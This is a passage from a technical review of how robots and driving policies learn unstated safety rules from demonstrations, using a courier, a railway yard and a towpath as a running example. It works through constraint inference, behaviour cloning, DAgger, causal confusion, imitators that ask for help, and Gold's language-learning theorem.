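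### Permitting only what someone has demonstrated

A learner can also avoid the yard by treating everything outside the demonstrations as unsafe. In *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2024) turn this idea into CoCoRL, a method with a guarantee. The demonstrators share a set of rules but may have different goals, and the learner doesn't need to know their goals.

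CoCoRL permits only mixtures of demonstrated behaviour. It summarises each demonstrator by the average totals of certain features, such as time spent in each place, and assumes that every rule caps some weighted sum of them. If two people respect a cap, any mixture of their behaviour respects it too. Suppose the rule allows one garden crossing a month on average, and one courier crosses 0.2 times a month and another 0.8 times. A learner that copies each half the time crosses 0.5 times a month on average. The learner keeps the rules no matter how inefficient the couriers are, as long as the couriers keep them.

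Lindner and colleagues also prove that no set of behaviour larger than the mixtures is certain to be safe. For any policy outside the mixtures, some set of rules forbids it and still leaves every demonstrator's behaviour optimal for some reward. These rules need not be plausible. In the garden example, never crossing falls outside the mixtures and might be unsafe, because a rule could in principle require regular crossings.

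CoCoRL therefore respects slack prohibitions without identifying them. If all the demonstrators take the street, the learner avoids both the yard and the towpath, and it keeps avoiding the towpath until a demonstrator walks along it.

The same work shows that IRL sometimes cannot capture shared rules, because it would have to express them as a single penalty added to each person's reward. Lindner and colleagues' example has one state and two actions, which we can picture as two bridges. Couriers may use each bridge for at most half of their crossings, so they must split their crossings evenly. One courier likes both bridges equally, and another gains one unit of reward from the north bridge. An even split is optimal for the first courier only if the penalty is the same on both bridges, and for the second only if it is one unit larger on the north bridge, so no single penalty works for both.

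Kim and colleagues point out that this result doesn't apply to their method, because it gives the shared rule a different weight in each task. In the example, the weight could be zero for the first courier and one for the second. An absolute ban doesn't cause the difficulty, since a large enough penalty on the yard keeps both couriers out. So the result is a reason to doubt IRL for quotas, but it doesn't change the earlier theorems' conclusion that the deliveries can't determine the penalty on the yard.

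Kim and colleagues object that a learner like CoCoRL, which only replays what experts did, cannot generalise meaningfully and may do very badly on a new task. Experiments by Lindner and colleagues support this objection in one setting and count against it in another. Lindner's team simulated 10-by-10 grids with 20 goals and limits on how often the traveller could visit 10 of the squares. CoCoRL stayed safe throughout, while three learners based on IRL did not. But when the goals moved, CoCoRL did exactly as well as a program that stored every demonstrated policy and picked the best one for the new goals. If the features record every state and action and the reward is a weighted sum of them, the best mixture of demonstrations that CoCoRL permits is always one of the demonstrations.

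In the driving simulation the features were coarser and included position, speed, heading and whether the car had crashed. From demonstrations of left and right turns at a junction, CoCoRL learned to drive straight on, safely and with a good reward. The program that reused stored policies could not do this, because nobody had demonstrated going straight. CoCoRL needed about 200 demonstrations to earn high rewards, and when it failed to find a permitted policy, the car waited at the junction. The engineer's choice of features therefore determines which new behaviour counts as a mixture of demonstrated behaviours, much as an assumption about what a rule depends on determined which unvisited hillsides Chou and colleagues' robot could rule out.

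### Penalising the unfamiliar

*Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) applies a milder version of the same caution. Its program, SafeQIL, trains a classifier to estimate the probability $\phi(s)$ that a state $s$ comes from the demonstrations, and adds a penalty of $|\log \phi(s)|$ where the state looks unfamiliar. The penalty is 0.7 at a probability of 0.5 and 4.6 at a probability of 0.01. Training also discourages the program from assigning an unfamiliar state a higher value than the demonstrated state it is paired with. SafeQIL doesn't infer a rule, so the yard and the towpath would receive similar penalties if they looked equally unlike the street.

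People steered simulated robots with a keyboard to produce 40 demonstrations for each of four tasks. None of the demonstrations incurred any safety cost. The next table compares SafeQIL with these demonstrations and with a learner that pursued the reward and ignored safety.

| Task | Safety cost, unconstrained learner | Safety cost, SafeQIL | Reward, SafeQIL | Reward, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
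| Reach goals among hazards | 49.2 | 34.2 | 5.3 | 11.4 |
| Circle inside a boundary | 392.2 | 29.3 | 27.1 | 24.3 |
| Press buttons | 299.3 | 70.1 | −3.8 | 14.1 |
| Push an object | 245.4 | 57.2 | −0.6 | 7.5 |

SafeQIL reduced the safety cost by 30% to 92%, but on three of the four tasks it was both less safe and less successful than the people it learned from. Methods that infer an explicit rule had mixed results on the same demonstrations. One of them did best of all on the boundary task, with a safety cost of 5.5, but on the task with hazards its safety cost was 63, worse than that of the learner that ignored safety. Those hazards were in the robots' way, so even rules that constrain what demonstrators do can be hard to learn from 40 human demonstrations.

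### Choosing tasks that press against the rule

If customers turn up at random, the courier may wait years for one who lives across the railway. A dispatcher who wondered about the yard could deliberately send the courier across the railway. Qiu, Chiu and Chou (2025) automate this choice with a method called GP-ACL in *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations*.

The program uses a few demonstrations to find the points where the unknown rule must have been binding, which are those where the demonstrator's path would fail the KKT conditions if there were no such rule. It trains only on these points because, by complementary slackness, the rest of the path shows only that the rule's boundary lies elsewhere. It then fits the binding points with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates an unknown function and gives a measure of uncertainty at every point.

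The program then draws several boundaries that are consistent with the model and finds the most uncertain point on each. For each point, it picks a start and a finish on either side, so that a demonstrator who prefers short paths will probably touch the boundary there. Where the start and finish should go depends on whether the boundary bulges outwards or curves inwards. Because the shape is unknown, the program requests a demonstration for each case. It then adds the new demonstrations to its data and repeats these steps.

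Qiu and colleagues compared this with choosing journeys at random. For a simulated wheeled vehicle and the hardest of three curved obstacles, the program correctly classified 99.56% of test points, compared to 94.92% with random journeys. For a simulated quadcopter and an hourglass-shaped obstacle, the figures were 99.19% and 94.23%. Most of the extra errors with random journeys were near the obstacle's edge. The gain was small for a simple rectangular obstacle, where accuracy rose from 96.92% to 97.62%.

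Of all these designs, active choice comes closest to reaching slack prohibitions, because it changes the task until the prohibition binds. But it can lack information about which places to test first. If the courier has only ever detoured around the garden, the program's uncertainty about the railway yard is the same as its uncertainty about every other distant, unvisited part of town. A dispatcher who knows what railways are like would try the yard first, but the program has no reason to.

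The method also needs someone to carry out the journeys. The program accepts a start or finish if it estimates at least a 55% chance that the place is permitted, or 30% in one of its searches, so it may sometimes assign a journey that starts in a forbidden place. Unlike the simulated demonstrators, a courier could object, and the objection would be useful evidence, just as an answer about a hypothetical journey would be.

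### Simulating what the expert could have done

Zhang and colleagues use the demonstrations as they are and vary the expert's actions in simulation, so nobody has to do anything unsafe. Their method, Counterfactual KKT, first learns from the demonstrations how actions change the state. It then takes stretches of 24 consecutive steps, generates 64 random variations of the expert's actions in each, and predicts where each variation would have led.

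The program scores each version by its reward over the $H = 24$ steps plus an estimate of what could follow:

$$\hat{J} = \sum_{h=0}^{H-1}\gamma^h\, r(x_h,u_h) + \gamma^H\,\hat{V}(x_H).$$

Here $x_h$ and $u_h$ are the predicted state and the action at step $h$, and $\hat{V}$ estimates the reward still to come from the final state. Without this last term, an altered version that gained a little reward early but ended in a state with little reward to come would score too high. The program scores the expert's own actions the same way from the same starting point, and it keeps an altered version only if it scores higher than the expert's actions.

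If the expert is truly optimal and the program's predictions are exact, a kept version must break the rule somewhere, by the same reasoning that Chou and colleagues apply to declined paths. The program therefore trains a neural network to give kept versions a positive average score, which means forbidden. Penalties based on the KKT conditions also keep the network's output on the demonstrations at or slightly below zero, so that the boundary doesn't drift far away.

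Neither condition holds exactly in practice. The estimate $\hat{V}$, for example, comes only from the expert's record, so it is least reliable in places the expert never visited. Still, when Zhang and colleagues checked the kept versions against the hidden rules of five simulated robots, between 92% and 100% of them contained a real violation.

The two sources of training correct each other's errors. When trained only on the simulated alternatives, the network rejected every state in the test data. When trained only on the demonstrations, it was too permissive for four of the five robots. For one of those four, 77% of the test data was permitted, but the network accepted 99%. When trained on both sources, it accepted 68% for that robot, which is somewhat too strict but much closer to the permitted share than rejecting everything.

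Zhang and colleagues compared the method with ICSDICE, an earlier program that also learns from recordings of possibly unsafe behaviour. In four simulated mazes, they measured the overlap between the learned and true forbidden regions by dividing the area the two share by their combined area, counting the shared part once. The overlap averaged 0.707 for the new method and 0.425 for ICSDICE. They marked the highest-scoring 15% of each map as forbidden for every method, so these figures measure how well each method located the forbidden region but not whether it would have got its size right.

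On the five robots, policies trained with the new method's rule spent 34.6% to 96.8% fewer time steps in violation than those trained with ICSDICE's. The largest fall, from 87.5 steps per thousand to 2.8, was for a robot with a speed limit. The smallest, from 83.0 to 54.3, was for a robot that had to stay on one side of a line. Zhang and colleagues note that simulated alternatives are especially informative about a speed limit because the robot is rewarded for speed, so increasing its reward pushes it straight towards the limit. But violations by another robot with a speed limit fell by only 56%.

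In the courier's case, the program would generate small variations on the walk to the usual customer. A route through the garden gate saves two minutes, so the program keeps it and learns to forbid the garden. A route through the yard adds eight minutes, and the program discards it. A slack prohibition produces no training signal however many variations the program tries, and the network's output for the yard depends on how it generalises from the garden. The program also searches only near the demonstrations, so it can miss a binding rule if breaking it helps only after a long departure from the expert's path.

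Keeping the slower variations too would bring the yard into the training data, but also the towpath. The filter leaves both out because the courier had no use for either.

### Rules chosen to get in the way

In the robot experiments, researchers invent a rule, add it to a simulation and train experts to follow it, which limits what the experiments can show. According to Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022) in *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, researchers use this design because they need a known rule to score the learned one against, and nobody knows the exact rules that real agents such as human drivers obey.

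They then have to make sure that the rule affects the experts' behaviour. In this benchmark, simulated robots earn reward for the distance they cover, and the hidden rule forbids them to go in the direction in which they move most easily. Liu and colleagues describe such a robot as "likely to violate the constraints" in pursuit of reward. In another task, a pendulum earns more reward on the left but is forbidden to go too far left. This is a sensible way to test whether a program can learn a binding rule, and a program that fails there is unlikely to do better elsewhere.

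The measures of success also don't test whether a learner has found slack rules. The benchmark records how often the learner breaks the hidden rule and how much reward it collects before the first violation. If the hidden rules were slack, a learner that knew nothing about them could score perfectly on both. The benchmark also adopts Scobee and Sastry's goal of recovering the smallest set of constraints that best explains the expert's behaviour. A slack prohibition explains nothing in that behaviour, so by this standard a program that correctly reported the yard ban would have included an unnecessary rule.

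Some experiments include slack rules, usually by accident. Lindner and colleagues placed their restricted squares at random, so some probably made no difference to any demonstrator. But their method, CoCoRL, avoids such squares because it avoids everything unfamiliar. Scobee and Sastry's ban on one diagonal move was nearly slack, and their program missed it.

A direct test would train the learner on deliveries to the depot's side of the railway, then give it one parcel for a customer across the tracks and another for a customer on the canal. It would count how often the learner trespassed in the yard and how often it refused to use the towpath. The training deliveries give the learner almost no way to tell the two places apart, so to pass, it would already have to know something about railways and canals.

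## How imitators behave where no demonstration reaches

Constraint inference produces a map of forbidden places that an engineer can check for mistakes. A delivery robot that only copies the courier's actions has no such map. The first time the street is closed, the robot will still do something, but the courier's demonstrations don't determine what it will do.

### What cloning leaves open

Behaviour cloning adjusts a policy until it predicts the demonstrator's action in each demonstrated situation. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, write the simplest version as

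$$\hat{\pi} = \arg\min_{\pi \in \Pi} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{H} \sum_{h=1}^{H} \mathbb{1}\{\pi(x_h^i) \neq a_h^i\}.$$

There are $n$ demonstrations of $H$ steps each. At step $h$ of demonstration $i$, $x_h^i$ is the state and $a_h^i$ is the demonstrator's action. The last term is 1 if the policy would have acted differently and 0 otherwise. $\Pi$ is the set of policies the program can represent.

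This sum includes only states that the demonstrator visited. Changing the policy's action at the yard gate doesn't change the sum, so two policies can both score perfectly and still differ everywhere the courier never went. Suppose the town has 25 squares, the courier can move in eight directions from each, and the route passes through 7 of the squares. A policy can take any action in each of the other 18, so $8^{18}$ policies, or about 18 quadrillion, fit the deliveries perfectly.

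Training produces one of these policies, depending on the network's design, its starting weights and any data it learned from beforehand. Networks tend to treat similar inputs alike, so if the yard gate looks like the corner where the courier turns left, the robot will probably turn left at the gate. The turn may be harmless, but it doesn't depend on whether the yard is forbidden. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026), a paper on robots that turn camera images and written instructions into movements, notes that imitation learning only reproduces behaviour found in the data and does not explicitly enforce safety when the robot is in use.

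### How small mistakes compound

A copy can reach unfamiliar places even when the street is open, because its own mistakes take it there. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a bound on the damage. Suppose the copy picks the wrong action with probability $\varepsilon$ in the states that the demonstrator visits, and each step can cost between 0 and 1. Over $H$ steps, the copy's expected cost exceeds the demonstrator's by at most

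$$H^2 \varepsilon.$$

One factor of $H$ comes from the number of chances to make a first mistake, and the other from the number of later steps that can go wrong because of it. If a delivery takes 200 decisions and the copy errs once in 1,000 decisions, a copy that recovered immediately would make 0.2 mistakes per delivery on average. The bound allows an average of up to $200^2 \times 0.001 = 40$ mistakes.

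Errors do add up to roughly this much in some problems. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites an example by Kääriäinen in which a program predicts a sequence, using each prediction as the input for the next. With 200 steps and an error rate of one in 1,000, the example's formula gives about 18 mistakes. The program learned only from correct inputs, so it never learned what to do after a wrong one. A robot that takes one wrong turn off the street has the same problem, because the courier never had to find the way back from the yard gate.

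Foster and colleagues show that the quadratic growth can be avoided. They measure error by logarithmic loss, which penalises a policy by how improbable it made the demonstrator's actions, instead of counting wrong actions. They also assume that the demonstrator always does the same thing in the same state, that the copy uses the same parameters at every step, and that the program can represent the demonstrator's policy. Then doubling the length of the task doubles the number of demonstrations needed for a given accuracy, whereas the older bound would quadruple it. If the total reward for a task has a fixed range, the number needed does not depend on the task's length. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer tasks did not make the copies worse. For demonstrators who act partly at random, the quadratic growth remains in general, though not in tasks where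 mistakes are easy to recover from.

This makes a well-trained copy less likely to drift off the street. But the guarantee covers only trips of the same kind as the demonstrated ones, not what the copy does after it has left the street or when the street is closed.

### Labelling the states that the learner reaches

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed a repair called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. DAgger first trains a clone of the expert on ordinary demonstrations. It then runs the clone and records the states that the clone reaches, and the expert specifies what to do in each. DAgger adds these answers to the data, trains a new clone on everything collected so far, and repeats the process. The training data gradually include the situations that the clone's own mistakes produce.

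If the final policy errs with probability $\varepsilon$ in the states it reaches itself, its extra cost is at most $uH\varepsilon$, where $u$ is the most a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the courier could always undo a wrong turn at a cost of 3, the bound for the 200-step delivery would fall from 40 to 0.6. This improvement depends on mistakes being recoverable, because $u$ can be as large as $H$ when one wrong action ruins the rest of the trip, which makes the bound quadratic again. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that in the worst case no method that queries the expert can improve on cloning.

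The extra labels can help a great deal. Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game whose track floats in space, so a kart can fall off at any point. With ordinary cloning, more laps by a human expert did not reduce the number of falls, because the laps were all very similar. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off after 15 rounds of training, each adding about one lap of data. In a version of *Super Mario Bros.*, the cloned player often got stuck against obstacles. The expert, a planning program, always jumped from some distance away, so no demonstration showed how to get past an obstacle from right beside it.

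A DAgger robot that strayed to the yard gate would learn from the courier to turn round. While the street is open, turning round is right whether the courier avoids the yard because of the ban or because of the extra 8 minutes. But if the street never closes during training, the robot never reaches the situation where the reason matters, so the courier never labels it. The robot also receives advice only after it gets into trouble. The racing game put the kart back on the track after each fall, but a robot on a railway line may not get a second attempt.

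### Right actions for the wrong reasons

An imitator can predict the demonstrator's actions accurately and still depend on the wrong features of the situation. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car with a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. A network that sees both the road and the dashboard can predict braking very well from the light alone. But when the network drives, the light stays off until the network brakes, and the network doesn't brake until the light comes on. A network that can't see the dashboard drives better, despite having less information, because it has to use the road ahead.

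The paper tests this with five simulated tasks, including a hopping robot and three Atari games. Each task had two versions, and in one of them the learner also saw the expert's previous action, which the games displayed as a small number on the screen. The networks and demonstrations were otherwise the same, and in both versions the learners almost perfectly predicted expert actions they had not trained on. Learners without the extra information approached the expert's performance as the number of demonstrations grew, while those with it needed many more demonstrations or never caught up. In Pong, the learner with the extra information predicted the expert better but played worse.

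Wang and colleagues found the same pattern in an experiment on driving in a realistic video game, and de Haan and colleagues reproduce their results. A network that saw the car's past positions predicted the demonstrations better than one that did not. But it drove only about half as far as the other network and averaged 6.5 collisions to the other's 3.4, although the number of collisions varied widely.

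The robot that copies the courier could make this kind of error about the yard. Suppose the street has lamps and the yard has none. A robot that walks towards lamps reproduces every delivery and stays out of the yard. If the railway then puts up lamps in the yard, the robot may walk in, even though it had always stayed out before.

De Haan and colleagues propose finding the true causes by experiment. With $m$ features, the expert might be using any of $2^m$ sets. The researchers train one network that can work with any of these sets, then either run the resulting policies and compare their rewards, or ask the expert about the states where the policies disagree most. Both methods use information that the demonstrations do not contain. On two of the simpler tasks, a few tens of trial runs were enough to identify the correct features. Asking the expert also helped on these tasks and took far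 fewer questions than DAgger, which needed tens of thousands for the hopping robot, but it did not work in the Atari games.

*Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) calls this family of errors a persistent hazard of imitation learning. For instance, some general-purpose robot policies base their actions on the camera's viewpoint instead of the instruction they received. Researchers have found separate fixes for several such cases, but according to the paper, nobody has shown that any of these fixes works in another case.

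### Sixty days of driving

An early large-scale attempt to imitate human drivers ran into most of these problems. Researchers at the self-driving car company Waymo trained a network on about 30 million examples of expert driving, equivalent to some 60 days at the wheel. *ChauffeurNet* (Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale, 2018) reports that pure imitation was not enough. The imitating network could get stuck behind a car parked on a narrow street, or hit it, when there was room to go round.

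Bansal and colleagues also noticed that a network given the car's past movement as input may learn to stop at a stop sign only if the car is already slowing down. It predicts the expert's stops correctly because expert drivers brake gradually. When the network drives by itself, nothing starts the braking, so it never stops. To prevent this, they hid the past movement in half of the training examples.

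The data contained no real collisions. Bansal and colleagues concluded that the idea of avoiding them was only implicit in the data and would not generalise well, so they created examples of bad driving. They took a recorded stretch of driving, shifted the car by up to half a metre in each direction at the midpoint, turned it by up to 60 degrees, and fitted a smooth path through the new position. Some of these paths hit other vehicles or left the road. The researchers then penalised any overlap between the car's predicted position and other objects, and any part of the car that was off the road. In some training examples they removed the reward for imitation, leaving only penalties of this kind.

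In a simulated test with 20 variations of the parked car, the final model collided in 10% of cases, though some of these collisions may have been unavoidable at the speed the test set. All the simpler versions collided about half the time, including those that had the artificial paths and the penalties but always imitated the recorded path as well. In another test, which started the car off-centre on a curved road, the pure imitator never recovered and the final model always did.

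The pure imitator was nevertheless better at predicting what human drivers did next, so a test that only compared predictions with recorded driving would have ranked the two models in the wrong order. Sixty days of collision-free driving had not been enough to teach an aversion to collisions, and the final model's aversion came largely from engineers defining collisions and penalizing them.

### Rule-breaking by recent robots and driving models

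Later models are much larger and learn from more varied data, but the gap still appears in recent tests. The test closest to a slack prohibition uses robot arms. In LIBERO, a standard set of simulated household tasks, objects rarely get in the arm's way, so a policy can do well without having learned to avoid them. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *VLSA*, put everyday objects near the target or directly in the arm's path and ran 1,600 episodes. A leading model, $\pi_{0.5}$, completed 17.1% of them without a collision, and another, OpenVLA-OFT, only 5.7%.

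Hu and colleagues then added an explicit rule. A separate model identified the most dangerous obstacle, and a filter changed the arm's movements as little as possible to keep the hand away from that obstacle. The share of episodes without a collision rose to 68.9%, and the share of tasks completed from 57.8% to 67.5%, partly because the arm no longer knocked things over. In *VLPSA*, Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026) applied a filter that protects the whole arm and raised the collision-free share for $\pi_{0.5}$ from 23.1% to 91.2%. But a filter can also create unfamiliar situations. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, it sometimes lifted the arm to heights that were rare in the training data, where the imitator behaved erratically and failed to finish the task.

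Some of these collisions may reflect general clumsiness. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) checked policies on existing tasks, without added obstacles, for problems such as pressing too hard or disturbing nearby objects. Fifteen tabletop policies with success rates above 90% were still unsafe in 18% to 28% of episodes. To measure the effect of unfamiliarity, we need to compare the same model in familiar and unfamiliar versions of one situation.

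*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) tested seven learned driving models in a simulator on 100 pairs of routes. The routes in each pair had the same road and traffic and differed only in one new element, such as an animal in place of a pedestrian. The models' success rates fell by an average of 22.8% on the unfamiliar routes. For the four best models, the drop was largest where the car needed a behaviour that is rare in the training data, such as stopping and waiting because both lanes are blocked. On those routes, a score that combines success with driving quality fell by 53.6%.

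Perception errors do not fully explain these failures. One model, PlanT 2.0, received the exact position of every object from the simulator, yet its score fell by 69.5% when vehicles or hay bales blocked the whole road. Another detected a vehicle across its path and still planned to continue at full speed. Gerstenecker and colleagues also extended a program with hand-written driving rules to handle the new situations, and it succeeded on 97.0% of the familiar routes and 95.3% of the unfamiliar ones. The routes were therefore passable, although the program had exact information and its developers knew which situations it would face.

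### An imitator that asks when it is unsure

These results might be evidence only against poor imitators, not against imitation in general. An imitator that matched the courier closely enough would hardly ever enter the yard, because the courier hardly ever does. It wouldn't need to represent the rule, and nobody would have to work out whether the courier stays out to obey the rule or to save time.

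This argument requires an imitator that keeps the demonstrator's rare events rare, and a close overall match doesn't guarantee that. Suppose the courier would enter an open yard once in 3,000 trips, and a copy's probability of any event differs from the courier's by at most one percentage point. The copy could still enter the yard on about 1% of trips, or about 30 times as often.

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, designed one. It starts with a list of candidate models of the demonstrator, each with a prior weight, and updates the weights whenever it sees the demonstrator act. At each step it ranks the models by weight and takes seriously every model whose weight is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined weight of itself and all the models ranked above it. The probability that it takes action $a$ on its own is the lowest that any of these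 models assigns to $a$:

$$\pi_{\text{imitator}}(a) = \min_{\pi' \in \text{top models}} \pi'(a).$$

If the models assign different probabilities, these minimums add up to less than 1. With the remaining probability $\theta$, the imitator lets the demonstrator decide.

Suppose the imitator is still considering two models of the courier, one in which the courier always takes the quickest route and one in which the courier takes the quickest route that avoids the yard. On ordinary mornings both models predict the street, so the imitator takes it without asking. When the street closes, the first model predicts the 15-minute route through the yard and the second predicts the 20-minute towpath. The minimum probability across the two models is zero for each route, so the imitator is certain to ask. The courier takes the towpath, which rules out the first model, so the imitator can act without asking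 the next time the street closes.

Here, the same ambiguity that made constraint inference fail leads the imitator to ask when the answer matters, so it can respect a prohibition the demonstrators never came near violating before it has learned that prohibition.

An absolute prohibition holds as long as the true model of the demonstrator stays among the top models. The true model gives the forbidden act a probability of zero, so the minimum across the top models is also zero, and the demonstrator won't choose the act when asked. Cohen and colleagues prove that the true model stays among the top models forever with probability at least $1-\alpha/w$, where $w$ is its prior weight. With ten equally weighted models and $\alpha = 0.01$, the chance that it ever drops out is at most 10%.

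Their main theorem covers acts that are merely unlikely. Let $p$ be the probability that some bad event would happen within $t$ steps if the demonstrator were acting throughout. The probability that it happens under the imitator, while the true model remains among the top models, is at most

$$\frac{t^2 s}{\left(\ln\dfrac{t^2 s}{27p} - 3\ln\ln\!\left(1+\dfrac{t^{2/3}s^{1/3}}{3p^{1/3}}\right)\right)^3}, \qquad s = \frac{k}{\alpha^{3}}\left(\frac{24}{w}+12\right),$$

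where $k$ is the number of actions. As $p$ shrinks towards zero, so does the bound, but extremely slowly. With four actions, 200 steps and the ten models above, $s$ is about a billion. For the theorem to guarantee a risk below 1%, $p$ would have to be less than about $10^{-69{,}000}$. The theorem establishes that this kind of protection is possible in principle, and its numbers say little about a courier who blunders into the yard once in 3,000 trips.

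The quantity $s$ also limits requests. If $\theta_t$ is the probability of asking at step $t$, then the expected sum of $\theta_t^3$ over all steps is at most $s$. Requests therefore become rarer, although they may never stop. Reducing $\alpha$ to 0.0001 would cut the chance of losing the true model from 10% to 0.1%, but it would raise that limit by a factor of a million.

An imitator can ask for help far less often than these limits allow. Cohen and colleagues simulated a travel agency employee who chooses restaurants for three fussy clients. The imitator had about half a million candidate models of the employee's habits, and over 32,768 steps it asked for help about 487 times on average. Three in eight steps involved a recommendation, so it asked about roughly 4% of the recommendations. No client left in any of 20 runs. Unlike DAgger, the imitator doesn't need an environment that restarts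 after each disaster.

The assumptions are demanding. The true model of the demonstrator must be on the list. If every model on the courier's list lacks a yard ban, all of them will predict going through the yard when the street closes, and the imitator will do so without asking. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is infeasible in many settings, since any computer model of a person will be somewhat wrong. Someone must also choose $\alpha$ well below the true model's prior weight, which nobody knows. The main theorem requires the world and the demonstrator to respond to an action in the same way whether the imitator or the demonstrator chose it. A demonstrator must also be on call, often at first and later at unpredictable times.

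Engineers can approximate the idea by training several networks and having the imitator ask for help when they disagree. Cohen and colleagues cite work by Menda and colleagues (2019) that did this and produced a more robust imitator. But networks trained on the same deliveries may all have learned to follow the lamps, in which case they will agree at the yard gate and the imitator won't ask for help.

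### Adding rewards and abilities to the copy

The case for relying on imitation depends on the finished system still being an imitator. But developers often train an imitator further to earn more reward, with language models as well as robots. To stop it from changing too much, they may add a penalty of $\lambda$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original imitator. For a single choice, the best policy under this combined objective multiplies the original imitator's probability for each option by $e^{R/\lambda}$, where $R$ is the option's reward, and then rescales the results to sum to 1.

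Suppose a copy of the courier has to reach the customer on the far side of the railway, where cutting through the yard saves 2 minutes, and the probability that it uses the yard is one in 3,000. If $\lambda$ is 1 minute, further training raises this to about one in 400. If $\lambda$ is 15 seconds, the odds rise by a factor of $e^8$, and the copy trespasses on about half its trips. Because training multiplies the odds, only a probability of exactly zero would be unaffected, and networks that compute their outputs with the Boltzmann formula never produce one.

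*DriveZero* (2026), which trains driving policies beyond what human demonstrations show, measured something similar with traffic lights. It counted red-light violations in recorded scenes where the human driver had obeyed the light. A policy given the traffic lights as input, but no reward for obeying them, had a violation rate of 3.88%. Adding such a reward reduced the rate to 2.03%. It also lowered all six of the policy's benchmark scores, which don't count red-light violations, so choosing by score alone would have favored the policy that ran more red lights.

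New abilities weaken the protection in a different way. In *When a Robot Is More Capable Than a Human*, Li, Jain and colleagues (2025) study demonstrators whose equipment limits them. A person steering a robot arm with a joystick may be able to move it along only a few axes at a time, so the demonstrations are slow and jerky, and a robot that copies them will be too. Li and colleagues want the robot to do better. In their formal setup, the demonstrator chooses from a restricted set of actions in each state, while the robot can choose from the full set.

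One method discards the demonstrator's actions and keeps only the progress towards the goal. A network learns to score each demonstrated state higher the closer it is to the goal, and the robot is rewarded for moving to states with higher scores. The robot also explores states that no demonstrator visited. When it passes through them between two states with reliable scores, the program fills in the scores along the way, so new shortcuts are rewarded too. A real robot arm trained this way completed a pick-and-place task in 12 seconds, compared with 100 seconds using behaviour cloning.

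Li and colleagues list indirect control, the physical set-up and hardware safety among the reasons why a demonstrator's actions may be restricted. A prohibition restricts them in the same formal sense. The method does not require information about which actions were unavailable or why, so it cannot keep a restriction that someone imposed on purpose while removing one that came from the joystick. Applied to the courier's deliveries, it would reward a robot for any quicker route from the depot to the customer, including one across the garden, which the courier had avoided every day. If the robot could cross rough ground fast enough, it would also learn to cut through the yard.

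The imitator that Cohen and colleagues describe would not make this mistake, because it never does anything on its own that a credible model of the courier would not do. For the same reason, it could not deliver parcels faster than the courier.

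## How people learn rules without seeing them broken

Most adults know that couriers may not cut through a railway yard, although few have watched a courier who had a reason to try. If watching what people do, however long, can't establish such a rule, people must either learn it from something else or assume it. Linguists have long discussed a similar puzzle about how children, who hear mostly correct sentences, come to know that many sentences they have never heard are wrong.

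### Gold's theorem

In 1967, the mathematician E. Mark Gold formalized the puzzle. In his model, a language is a set of sentences, and the learner has a list of languages it might be hearing. A teacher presents sentences from one of them in any order, with any repetitions, as long as every sentence eventually appears. The learner guesses the language after each sentence. It succeeds if it makes only a finite number of wrong guesses and then stays with the right one. The encyclopedia article *Language identification in the limit* notes that the learner need not know it has succeeded, since a counterexample to any guess might still come much later.

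Suppose there is a series of languages whose only word is "ha". Language 1 contains only the sentence "ha". Language 2 contains "ha" and "ha ha", language 3 adds "ha ha ha", and so on without end. Another language, the unlimited one, contains every sentence of one or more ha's.

No learner can identify all the numbered languages and the unlimited one. If a learner can identify every numbered language, a teacher can prevent it from settling on the unlimited one. The teacher repeats "ha" until the learner guesses language 1, which it must eventually do because an endless run of "ha" is a valid presentation of that language. The teacher then mixes in "ha ha" until the learner guesses language 2, then "ha ha ha", and so on. Every sentence of the unlimited language eventually appears, so the learner should settle on that language, but it keeps changing its guess forever. Gold proved that the same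 problem arises for any list that contains all the finite languages and at least one infinite language over the same alphabet, as Alves (2021) recounts in *Language learnability in the limit for general metrics*.

Correct sentences will eventually expose a guess that is too narrow, but they can't expose one that is too permissive. If the teacher is using language 3 and the learner guesses the unlimited language, the learner will only ever hear one, two or three ha's, all of which fit the guess. A single "ha ha ha ha" labelled as wrong would disprove it. Gold found that learners can identify far more languages when the teacher labels every possible sentence as correct or incorrect.

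Alves also credits Angluin (1980) with working out exactly which families of languages a learner can identify from correct sentences alone. Roughly, each language must contain a finite set of telltale sentences that do not all appear in any smaller language in the family. Once the learner has heard them all, it can guess that language without being too permissive. The unlimited language of laughter has no such set, because any finite set of its sentences also belongs to one of the numbered languages.

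If we replace sentences with places, the guess that couriers may go anywhere is like the unlimited language, because no lawful trip can contradict it. A cautious learner would permit only the places where it has seen the courier. In Gold's model this would work for any town, because a town has a finite number of places and the courier eventually visits every permitted one. Real deliveries don't cover every permitted place, since the courier is allowed to use the towpath but never does.

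### When missing examples are suspicious

Gold's teacher can withhold a sentence for as long as it takes to mislead the learner. If the teacher instead picks sentences at random from the language in use, all equally likely, each sentence has a one in three chance of coming next in language 3 and a one in ten chance in language 10. If the learner hears five sentences and none has more than three ha's, the odds of language 3 over language 10 are multiplied by $(10/3)^5$, or about 410. A learner that had guessed language 10 can now switch to language 3, although nobody has told it that longer sentences are wrong.

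Psychologists call this the size principle. Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2023), in *Rational learners and parochial norms*, credit it to Tenenbaum and Griffiths (2001) and write the probability of $n$ examples $D$ under a hypothesis $h$ as

$$P(D \mid h) = \left(\frac{1}{\text{size}(h)}\right)^{n}.$$

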